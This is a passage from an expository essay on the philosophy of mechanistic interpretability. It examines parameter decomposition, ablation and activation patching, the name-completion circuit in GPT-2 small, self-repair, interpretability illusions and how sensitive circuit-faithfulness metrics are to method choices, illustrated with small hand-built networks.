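Each term c measures how far the incoming activations point along the direction v_c, and writes that amount along the direction u_c. A further term makes up any difference between the sum of these terms and W. A separate network estimates each term's importance at each position in the text, from 0 to 1. Removing a term where its importance is 0, wholly or partly, should not affect the output. Training checks this by removing unimportant terms in random combinations, and in combinations that an adversarial search picks to change the output as much as possible.

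Trying different combinations matters because two components may cancel each other out. In that case, removing either one alone has an effect, but removing both has none. Bushnaq and colleagues count both components as important here.

They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 terms, about 10,000 had noticeable importance, and the model used an average of about 205 of them at each position in a text. The components in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, which is evidence against treating single heads as the natural units. The components also have specific effects. Given the text "< u , v", the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two components lowered this to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions to other closing symbols.

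However, the terms that the method classes as unused still make some difference. When the researchers kept only the terms with an importance above zero, the model performed about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. An adversarial search also found damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant terms. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 with 20 steps of search and 40.2 with 320. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that requiring complete robustness may be too strict, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that normally contribute almost nothing.

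Components of this kind are better candidates for parts of the network than a transcoder's units are, because every combination of them is a possible setting of the original network's weights. This does not establish that they are *the* parts. Bushnaq and colleagues say that components with all the desired properties would be strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but only if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

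### Whether there is one correct decomposition

The weights between the two hidden layers of the small network show how the question arises. Let s = h1 + h2 and t = h3 + h4, the sizes of the differences within the two pairs. We can divide these weights by pair. One component reads s, adds it to g1 and g3, and subtracts it from g2. The other reads t, adds it to g2 and g4, and subtracts it from g1. (The ReLU in g1 and g2 comes afterwards.)

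We can also divide the same weights by sum and difference. One component reads s + t and adds half of it to each of g3 and g4. The other reads s − t, adds it to g1 and subtracts it from g2, then adds half of it to g3 and subtracts half from g4. Both divisions add up exactly to the original weights. A component is needed on an input if removing it changes Y:

| Which pairs differ | Example | Needed when divided by pair | Needed when divided by sum and difference |
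|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0, 0, 0) | none | none |
| only the first | (1, 0, 0, 0) | first pair | sum and difference |
| only the second | (0, 0, 1, 0) | second pair | sum and difference |
| both | (1, 0, 1, 0) | first pair and second pair | none |

The last row has two components that cancel. Removing the first-pair component from (1, 0, 1, 0) makes it look as if only the second pair differs, so Y rises from 0 to 0.01. Removing both brings Y back to 0.

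Each row covers four of the sixteen inputs of 0s and 1s, so both divisions need one component per input on average, and neither is better at using as few components as possible. This changes with other inputs. On (2, 0, 1, 0), the division by pair needs both components, while the other division needs only the sum. Dividing by sum and difference therefore needs fewer components on a set with many such inputs, while dividing by pair needs fewer on a set in which usually only one pair differs. The best choice of parts thus depends on the choice of the whole.

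Some recent methods use this dependence. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey recover only the components that process inputs of interest, which can range from a single prompt to a large subtask, and leave everything else to one catch-all component. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) note that the weights alone do not determine a unique decomposition. They narrow the options by tying each component to the activation features it reads or writes, and apply the method to Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. In the small network, this would determine the decomposition if we already knew whether the features were s and t or their sum and difference. Otherwise, we would still have to choose between those two sets of features in the activations.

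*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects the assumption that there is "One True Decomposition". Its main example is feature splitting. When researchers give a sparse autoencoder a longer list of features, a feature for mathematical text may divide into separate features for algebra and geometry, and there is no principled way to choose the list's length. This looks like a failure only if one assumes that there is a right length. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts. The paper recommends judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

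Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view. They hold that a network contains a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of its learned internal structures. The features in this account are like subatomic particles, which scientists have to posit before they can find them. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer match the model's. They argue that without such a target, an explanation could be just a plausible story that happens to fit the outputs.

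They are right that an explanation can be wrong even if it gives the right outputs, and the substitute with eight units is an example. But their definition does not select a single set of parts, because the two divisions of the weights produce exactly the same activations at every layer and are therefore both perfectly faithful. There may be one correct account of what the network computes at each layer but several correct ways to divide that computation into components.

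The comparison with organs, cells and molecules does not fit this case either. Those are nested inside each other, whereas the pair components and the sum and difference components are alternative divisions at the same level. Feature splitting is different again, because it divides a feature such as mathematics into kinds, such as algebra, rather than components. Researchers can accept several decompositions here, but they should say which one a circuit claim uses, because two published circuits with different members may be compatible.

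### Weights as parts of a mechanism

A prompt changes a network's activations but leaves its weights alone, and in this respect weights resemble the bracket that holds a bicycle's spindle. (Transformers also have "attention weights", which settle how much a head draws on each position. These vary with the prompt, so for this purpose they count as activations.)

The weight on the connection from x1 to h1, which is 1, can serve as a test case. If we set it to zero and present (1, 0, 0, 0), h1 stays at zero and the answer changes. But no input changes the weight. The accounts of constitution treat it as follows when the whole is a single run of the network:

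| Account | Is the weight a constituent? |
|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability as a sufficient condition | Undecided, because only the bottom-up manipulation works |
| Mutual manipulability as a necessary condition | No, because the top-down manipulation fails |
| Matched interlevel experiments | The test cannot establish it, but Craver and colleagues accept stable structures as components |
| A causal path from input to output | No, because the input does not affect the weight |
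| A path and whatever modulates it | Yes, as a modulator |
| No De-Coupling | No, because the activations stay coupled to the run without it |
| Krickel's temporal stages | No, because no earlier stage of the run affects it |

Distinguishing a part from its properties makes it seem much less odd to leave out the weights, which interpretability researchers spend so much effort studying. Mechanists describe a mechanism in terms of entities, which have stable properties, and the activities they engage in. The connection from x1 to h1 is an entity, and its weight is one of its properties, as stiffness is a property of a heart valve. The connection's activity is to pass on x1 multiplied by the weight. It passes on 1 when the input is (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0 when the input is (0, 0, 0, 0), and blocking this activity changes the answer. The connection can therefore be a constituent even on accounts that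 exclude the weight.

The components of a parameter decomposition are also fixed, but the amount that each one passes on varies with the prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish this amount from the component's importance to the output, since later parts of the network may cancel what the component does. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), for example, the component that reads s + t passes on a total of 2, but removing it makes no difference to Y.

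The status of the weights changes if the whole is the rule that assigns outputs to inputs, rather than a single run. Prompts don't change this rule. If the architecture is fixed, only a change to the weights can. Suppose we raise both of the 0.99 weights to 1. Then Y is the larger of zero and |s − t| − (s + t). Since s and t are never negative, Y is always zero. The network now outputs "same relation" for every input, although none of the eight hidden activations has changed on any input.

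If we apply the reasoning behind No De-Coupling to this whole, the weights would be constituents, because every cause of a change in the rule also changes a weight. The hidden activations would not be, because the rule can change while they stay the same. This stretches the theory, which its proponents state for activities, because having a certain value is not an activity. But it explains why researchers can reasonably disagree about whether weights are parts of a mechanism. They can treat the weights as given when they want to explain a particular completion, but not when they want to explain an ability.

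### How the circuit came to exist

Kästner and Crook distinguish the structure programmers specify, such as the number of layers, from the structure that emerges in training. Because the weights change as this structure emerges, it is easy to confuse the etiological explanation of how a circuit arose with the constitutive explanation of what it does now.

Networks can have the same structure, and even identical weights, but different histories. Olah and colleagues' hand-made curve detector had much the same structure as the trained one. Geiger and colleagues designed the small network by hand, but if training another network produced identical weights, h1 would play the same role in both. An account of the training would explain why the second network contains h1, but it would not help explain how h1 contributes to comparing the pairs.

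Rabiza's description shows how the mechanism for learning to classify images can be confused with the mechanism for classifying them. It lists activation, back-propagation and error minimisation as activities of a network's components during training. Back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error so that the training procedure can adjust the weights. It is part of the learning mechanism, in which the weights change in response to each example and affect later performance, but not of the mechanism by which the trained network classifies an image. Rabiza's account of classification after training is clearer because it treats the setting of the parameters as a condition that must be in place before the process starts.

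If a head starts copying names at the same point in training that the model becomes able to complete the sentences, the copying may have produced the ability, or the same training steps may have produced both separately. To find out what the head contributes now, researchers have to experiment on the finished model.

### Retraining as a top-down experiment

Researchers can attempt a top-down experiment on a network in two ways. They can change the prompt, which changes what the network does on that occasion but not the rule it follows, or they can retrain the network until it no longer has the ability in question.

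*The Neuroscience Lens* proposes intervening on the whole and checking for changes in the parts as the missing half of Craver's test. For example, researchers could fine-tune a model until it can no longer complete sentences with the right name, then check whether the name mover heads have lost the structure that lets them copy names. The guide says interpretability researchers rarely do this, although constitutive relevance requires it. It also argues that ablation is a weak test because the network has no chance to adapt to the loss. It contrasts ablation with lesions in biology, which it describes as permanent damage to a system that cannot adapt. This contrast is doubtful, since a zebra finch's song can recover after experimenters destroy a brain region.

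Retraining has an advantage over changing the prompt because it changes how the network responds to a given prompt. If the phenomenon is an ability, retraining is the manipulation that Baumgartner and Casini found missing from the revised test.

But retraining changes the ability only by changing weights, so it is not an ideal intervention on the whole with respect to one of its parts. If the name mover heads change, they do so because training altered their weights directly or altered earlier components that feed into them. The ability does not influence the heads in either case. Researchers could block the direct route by freezing the heads' weights, but the copying structure lies in those weights, so it could not change and the test could not succeed.

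The results of retraining would also be hard to interpret. Raising the two 0.99 weights to 1 removes the small network's ability to detect a mismatch but leaves h1 unchanged. Retraining would therefore provide no evidence that h1 is a constituent, even though h1 meets all four conditions of the matched interlevel experiments. In GPT-2 small, fine-tuning could leave the name mover heads intact and suppress the name at a later stage.

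The opposite error is possible too. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Weight decay would weaken the connection from h1 to the idle copy d, so d would change as the ability disappeared, even though d contributes nothing to the ability.

Retraining is more informative when done as a series of experiments. Researchers could remove the ability in many ways, with different data, different random seeds and different parts of the network frozen, and check whether the same group of components changes every time. No De-Coupling requires this kind of evidence, and a single run that removed the ability without changing the group would count against that group. Such a series tests whether the *weights* of those components are coupled to the ability. To test whether the heads are *active* in completing a sentence, researchers need to change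 the prompt and record the heads. Contrary to what the guide suggests, they do this all the time, and on Craver and colleagues' revised account it is already a top-down experiment.

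## What ablation and patching show about membership in a circuit

Recording a head while a model reads a prompt shows that the head responds to the prompt, but not that the response makes any difference. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the gap with block letters that someone throws into a pond. A sensitive instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would be no evidence that the pond represents the word. To find out whether a response matters, researchers have to interfere with it. Their methods correspond closely to the four conditions of matched interlevel experiments:

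| Condition | Experiment on a network | Example in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Ablate a component, or patch in its activity from an input that lacks the relevant information | Present the sentence about John and Mary, but give a name mover head the activity it has on a sentence with three different names |
| Stimulation | Patch in a component's activity from an input that has the relevant information, or add a chosen vector to the activations ("steering") | Present a sentence with three different names, but give the head the activity it has on the sentence about John and Mary |
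| Detection | Record the component | Present the sentence about John and Mary, and measure how much attention the head pays to "Mary" |
| Matching | Use only values that the component takes during the task | Take every replacement value from an ordinary run on a similar sentence |

Activation patching can inhibit or stimulate, depending on which input supplies the replacement. When testing a whole circuit, researchers can likewise run the model on an uninformative input and patch in the circuit's activity from an informative one, or run it on the informative input and replace everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the first method lets information escape through connections outside the circuit, while the second forces it through the circuit. The second is stricter because showing that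 an influence takes one route requires blocking the others, which is the reason Baumgartner and Casini gave in their counterexample to the four conditions.

### One unit, several verdicts

In the small network, unit g3 holds the size of the difference within the first pair, and the output unit subtracts 0.99 times that amount. Suppose the phenomenon is the network's answers to the sixteen inputs made of 0s and 1s. Setting g3 to zero changes none of these answers. If only the first pair differs, Y rises from 0.01 to 1, but both values mean "different relation". If both pairs differ, Y stays at 0, and in the remaining cases g3 is already zero. A researcher who relied on this ablation would leave g3 out of the circuit.

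But patching g3 to 1 on the input (0, 0, 1, 0) flips the answer from "different relation" to "same relation". Since g3 has the value 1 on half of the sixteen inputs, this is an ordinary value for it. Each of the three usual kinds of ablation therefore gives a different score:

| Replacement for g3 | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Zero | 16 |
| Its average over the sixteen inputs, 0.5 | 12 |
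| Its value on one of the sixteen inputs, chosen at random | 14 on average |

The size of the effect also depends on what the researcher measures. Zeroing g3 on (1, 0, 0, 0) does not change the answer but makes Y a hundred times larger, so one who measured Y would report a large effect.

Allowing larger inputs also changes the result of the zero ablation. On (5, 0, 1, 0), g1 is 4, g3 is 5 and g4 is 1, so the sum is 4 − 4.95 − 0.99, or −1.94, and the network correctly answers "same relation". Setting g3 to zero raises the sum to 3.01 and flips the answer to "different relation". If (5, 0, 1, 0) is Ψin and "same relation" is Ψout, g3 meets all four conditions, because setting it to 5 on (0, 0, 1, 0) also produces "same relation". When all inputs are 0 or 1, the inhibition condition always fails.

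These results do not contradict each other. On the simple path reading of causal betweenness, g3 is a constituent for both sets of inputs, because the input affects g3 and some change to g3 changes the answer. The four conditions establish this only for the larger set. A researcher who reports that "g3 is not in the circuit" has to specify the inputs, replacement and measure.

Another problem is that the successful patch on (0, 0, 1, 0) leaves g2, g3 and g4 all at 1. No input could do this, because g2 is zero whenever g3 and g4 are equal. The matching condition does not rule it out, since it compares the values of one part at a time. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that ablations can put a language model into combinations of activations that no input produces and that training has not prepared it to handle sensibly. We can use the formulas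 to explain the result for g3, but in a language model it is much harder to tell whether an effect reveals what a component does or only how the model reacts to an impossible state.

### The circuit for completing sentences with names

*Interpretability in the Wild* remains a useful case because it used several kinds of experiment on one task and reported where its circuit fell short. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the "logit difference", which is the score the model gives to the right name minus the score it gives to the other name, before it converts scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. (Choosing between two names is easier than producing the right word out of the whole vocabulary, and the right name had an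 average probability of only 49%.)

Knocking out a head meant replacing its activity with its average over sentences that used the same template but had three different names. This removed information about which name occurred twice but kept whatever was constant across the sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next.

They then worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching, which replaces a head's activity only along chosen routes. They first looked for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

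| Class | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" with the information that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared, and record where |
| Induction heads | Provide the same information by another route, using the marks left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name mover heads away from "John" |
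| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the regular name mover heads are out of action |

Knocking out a head shows that it matters but not what it does, so the researchers also tested what the heads do. They computed what a name mover head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the model's top five outputs in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activity from other sentences. When "John" was in a different position in the other sentence, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When only the name differed, it was less than 8% as large. These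 heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name is, not which name it is.

To evaluate the circuit as a whole, let M be the model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference after knocking out every head that is not in the set in brackets. The three criteria are:

1. Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
2. Completeness: |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit, where "\ K" means that K is knocked out.
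3. Minimality: for every member v of the circuit, there is some set K such that knocking out v as well as K makes a large difference to F.

Completeness and minimality together require a circuit to include all and only the relevant components, as the philosophers demand. Completeness is necessary because a model may contain two parallel circuits, either of which could do the task alone. Either circuit would be faithful by itself but would leave out half of the mechanism. Minimality applies an inhibition test to each component, and the set K allows the researcher to disable any backups first, as Craver recommends.

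The circuit was faithful, recovering 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was at least as faithful, so faithfulness could not be used to decide whether those heads belong. Completeness seemed good when the researchers chose K at random or knocked out one class of heads at a time. When they searched for the worst possible K, they found a gap of 3.09 between the model and the circuit, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently has resources for the task that the circuit lacks. Every member passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the logit difference.

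All these scores also depend on components that the experiments left running. Between its attention layers, GPT-2 small has layers of ordinary units, like those of the small network, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Knocking out any one MLP except the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. The MLPs are therefore like the kidneys, which both contribute even though removing one has little effect. The 87% measures how well the 26 heads do with the help of the MLPs.

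The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" too should confuse it. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone might have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the test doesn't depend on ablation, so it is independent support for their account.

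### Why a knockout can have little effect

When the researchers knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the task to fail. Other heads had started to copy the name, and the researchers added the eight most influential of them to the circuit as backup name mover heads.

Like a second kidney, the backup heads can compensate for a loss, but both kidneys normally regulate the blood, whereas the backup heads do not normally move the name. In that respect they are more like a car's spare tyre, which is part of the car but contributes nothing to an ordinary journey. On causal betweenness, the backup heads are constituents of the completion only when the regular heads are missing. They therefore belong to the mechanism if the phenomenon is the model's ability to complete the sentence despite damage. If the phenomenon is the completion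 as it normally happens, the published circuit is too large because it includes them.

Whether a head counts as a "backup" depends on which sentences researchers test. According to Rushing and Nanda, some backup heads move names in ordinary text without any knockout. Backup heads are in later layers than the regular ones, and they also begin to move names when a researcher feeds them the residual stream that the regular heads normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both kinds of head respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the regular heads usually respond first, which removes the need.

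To measure how common such compensation is, Rushing and Nanda use a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next word. If nothing later in the model reacted to an ablation, the score would change by exactly as much as the direct effect does. They define

self-repair = (change in the score) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Individual heads were ablated in several language models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better after the ablation than before.

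Some of this apparent compensation is just rescaling. Before the output, a language model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution has a larger effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat the number as a rough guide. The rescaling happens even for heads in the last layer, where no later head could take over.

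Another source of self-repair is called anti-erasure. Later units may partly cancel what a head writes, and when the head is ablated they have nothing to cancel. The small network is an extreme case. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), h1 adds 1 to the final sum through g1 and subtracts 0.99 through g3. Ablating h1 removes both contributions, so Y falls by only 0.01. Measured against the contribution through g1, 99% of the loss has been "repaired", although no unit has taken over the work of h1.

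A small effect can mean that the component does nothing, that another component has compensated for it, that the model has rescaled the other components' outputs, or that a component that was cancelling its effect has stopped doing so. Only the first is a reason to leave the component out of a circuit. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant or "important yet compensated for". Under the causal betweenness criterion, the head is a constituent because it responds to the input in the normal run and passes on the input's influence. To test this, researchers can prevent compensation by freezing the scaling factor or patching only some of the paths from the head.

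Self-repair may mislead researchers less often in practice than this suggests. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so researchers who underestimated the effects of those few by half would still include them in the circuit. The risk is greatest for borderline components and for narrow tasks where the compensation is nearly complete, as it was for the name mover heads.

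### Components that many tasks share

A component can also pass tests of inhibition and stimulation because almost everything the model does depends on it. *The Neuroscience Lens* gives the example of the residual stream at the start of the network, which every computation must pass through. The guide compares the stream to a factory's power line and suggests that Craver's criterion excludes both from the mechanism for a particular task.

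But the criterion does not exclude the residual stream. Unlike a power line, which supplies the same electricity whatever the factory makes, the residual stream changes with the prompt and passes the prompt's influence on to the output, so it lies causally between them. To exclude it from the circuit for completing sentences with names, we must also require that a component be specific to the task.

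Neuropsychologists test for specificity with a double dissociation, which Tim Shallice formalised in 1988. If damage to region A impairs speech, A may serve speech in particular, or it may be needed for every ability. But if damage to A leaves face recognition intact, and damage to region B impairs face recognition but not speech, then neither region is needed for both abilities.

In the small network, we can treat detecting a mismatch in the first pair and detecting one in the second as separate tasks. Setting h1 to zero makes the answer wrong on (1, 0, 0, 0) but not on (0, 0, 1, 0), and setting h3 to zero does the reverse. Holding Y at zero makes the answer wrong on both inputs, as we would expect of a bottleneck.

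For GPT-2 small, *The Neuroscience Lens* proposes comparing the name circuit with a published circuit for the "greater-than" task. In that task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Researchers would knock out each circuit and measure performance on both tasks. According to the guide, this test of specificity is the one the field most often skips. Mueller and colleagues likewise find that researchers seldom measure selectivity, because they assume that a small and faithful circuit will also be selective. This is a poor assumption because, as the residual stream shows, a circuit could be small and faithful precisely by consisting of bottlenecks.

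A double dissociation is good evidence that two circuits are distinct, but failing to find one does not show that a component lies outside a mechanism. The tongue, for example, belongs to the mechanisms for both speaking and swallowing. Similarly, the induction heads' part in the name circuit is well supported, but knocking them out would probably also impair the task they are better known for, continuing repeated sequences. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that even a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Specificity therefore matters for the claim that a circuit is *dedicated* to a task, but a component can belong to the mechanism for a task without being dedicated to it.

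### Directions that matter only when someone patches them

The problems so far concern whole components. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found another problem when researchers patch a single direction in activation space. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch changes the activations h to

h + (p₁ − p₀)v,

where p₀ is how far the activations extend along v in the current run, and p₁ is how far they extend along it in the other run. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

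Their smallest example has one input x and three hidden units, labelled a, b and c here. In every run, a = x, b = 0 and c = x. The output is 2b + c, so it always equals x. Only c carries the input to the output. Unit a changes with the input but feeds into nothing, like the idle copy d in the earlier network, and b could affect the output but never changes.

Suppose we run this network on x = 1 and patch the direction a + b with its value from a run on x = 5. The patch has to raise a and b equally, so a goes from 1 to 3 and b from 0 to 2. Unit c stays at 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if we had changed the input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The direction seems to carry the information because a varies with the input, but a is disconnected from the output. The patch changes the output by switching on b, which is normally dormant.

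The sum a + b meets all four conditions of matched interlevel experiments:

- Inhibition: on x = 5, patching the sum down to 1 changes the output from 5 to 1.
- Stimulation: on x = 1, patching the sum up to 5 changes the output from 1 to 5.
- Detection: on x = 5, the sum is 5 and so is the output.
- Matching: the sum takes only the values 1 and 5, which it also has in normal runs.

This makes it a more troublesome counterexample than Baumgartner and Casini's, which worked only because the background changed between experiments. Here the network stays the same. We can detect the problem with the matching condition only if we apply it to b separately, because b is always 0 in normal runs and the patch sets it to 2. As with the combination of h1 and d under Woodward's relaxed definition, the experiment leads us to attribute to a sum what one of its members can do.

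Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads send the position of the repeated name to the name mover heads, and the MLP in layer 8 lies between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction until patching it changes the output in the desired way, to look for the position of the names there. They compared the result with a direction in the residual stream, which does carry this information:

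| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name mover heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
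| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction of more than 100% means that the model favored the wrong name on average. The direction in the MLP has a considerable effect, but most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP makes the model favor the right name slightly more. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names, so such an effect cannot show that the direction belongs to a learned mechanism.

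Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard a direction that flips only 4% of answers as a failure to find any structure, not as a misleading success. They also object to measuring a patch by how much it changes the model's preference between names. If a patch lowered the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference would fall by about half, but the model would still choose the same name. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is significant, and three such components would change the answer.

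Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for illusions would reject clearly genuine directions, and they use unit c in the three-unit network as an example. Removing the part of c's direction that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector keeps only 20% of the effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. When it is rescaled to length 1, the patch keeps the whole effect and the output is 5. The check gives the same result for a + b, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and the rescaled vector lies along it in both cases. The check therefore does not reject c, contrary to their claim, but it also does not distinguish c from a + b.

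Their more fundamental objection is that there may be no fact about which direction is genuine. We can rewrite the output 2b + c as

(a + b) − (a − b) + c,

which in every normal run is x − x + x. On this description, a + b does carry the input towards the output, and a − b cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small example. They reply that the same move in a real model would require mixing the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream, which are different components.

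The disagreement is partly about what counts as a part, as it was for the two ways of dividing the small network's weights. a + b is a constituent if the parts are a + b, a − b and c, but not if they are a, b and c. For GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues have the stronger argument, since patching the whole MLP does not change the answer. The direction has its effect only when a patch separates it from the rest of the layer, which never happens in a normal run. Intervening on the direction changes the output, so it is causally relevant in Woodward's sense, but this gives little reason to think it is part of how the model completes the sentence.

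Wu and colleagues also searched the attention heads for information about the position of the names. One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped the answer in about 70% of cases, and one in the combined output of that layer's heads did so in 48%. No direction within a single head flipped any answers. They conclude that the information is spread over many heads, including some that are not in the published circuit. A single head could still make a contribution too small to flip an answer, but the results suggest that the boundary around the circuit's 26 heads is less sharp than a list makes it look.

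### How scores depend on the ablation

The name circuit's score of 87% came from one combination of methods. When Miller and colleagues changed the combination, the score for the same circuit ranged from below 0% to above 100%. It was higher when they ablated connections instead of whole heads, and lower when they replaced the ablated activity with activity from another sentence instead of an average. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave a higher score than averaging first and then calculating the percentage. The circuit also matched the model much better on average than on individual sentences, where a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

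Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a hand-written program, so its algorithm is known. The model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing this activity with its value on another input changes nothing, so the connection seems not to belong to the circuit, but replacing it with zero removes the position information the model needs, so the connection seems essential. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on models like this one, and all three seemed to make mistakes because they used replacements from other inputs while the answer key assumed replacement with zero. When the key assumed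 the same replacement as the methods, all three found the circuit perfectly.

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about the bicycle's bottom bracket. Replacing a component's activity with its value on another input tests only what varies with the input, so it cannot detect standing conditions, which merely have to stay the same. Replacing the activity with zero detects these as well. A researcher who chooses between these methods therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, whether standing conditions count as members of the circuit. Miller and colleagues give similar advice in different terms. They recommend zeros if the name circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and averages if the researcher takes that for granted.

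### Testing published circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing how well other circuits would do. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse.
- Independence: after the circuit is knocked out, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
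- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one, which they take from a random path added to the circuit.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. The two from models compiled from hand-written programs behaved as expected. The other four came from trained models. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the tests of independence and minimality, and one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The name circuit and the greater-than circuit failed all three tests. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the name circuit and about half of those from the greater-than circuit without making them much less faithful.

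This is compatible with the finding in *Interpretability in the Wild* that every head in the name circuit matters, because a head can matter even if some of its connections do not. The earlier test also let the researchers choose which other heads to knock out first, so a head only had to make a difference under favourable conditions. Shi and colleagues removed connections from an otherwise intact circuit, where redundancy can hide what a connection contributes. Their result is good evidence that the circuit contains more than it needs to reproduce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the extra connections play no part in the model.

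The published circuits are still far from arbitrary. The name circuit and the greater-than circuit were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The results for necessity were less clear. When activations were replaced with those from a similar but uninformative input, knocking out either circuit did more damage than knocking out the *entire* model. This is probably because replacing everything gives the model's normal response to the other input, while replacing only the circuit creates a mixture of activations that no input would produce. The effect disappeared when the replacements were zeros.

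The mechanistic interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes growing demands for reproducible and falsifiable claims about networks. A circuit claim can meet this standard only if it specifies the task, the replacement values and the measure, because changing any of these can reverse the result.

### Circuits in networks trained to be sparse

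Another approach is to train networks whose circuits are easier to identify. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit has few connections. For the same simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. A circuit could do its task with the rest of the model ablated, and ablating only the circuit severely impaired the task.

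The second result matters because a model with enough backups outside the circuit could still do the task after losing the circuit. The severe impairment suggests that these models have few such backups, at least for simple tasks. Neither test rules out shared components, since a general bottleneck would pass both.

Sparse models may also allow researchers to identify smaller parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, and that this is not true of ordinary models. The comparison included a sparse model trained on code, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

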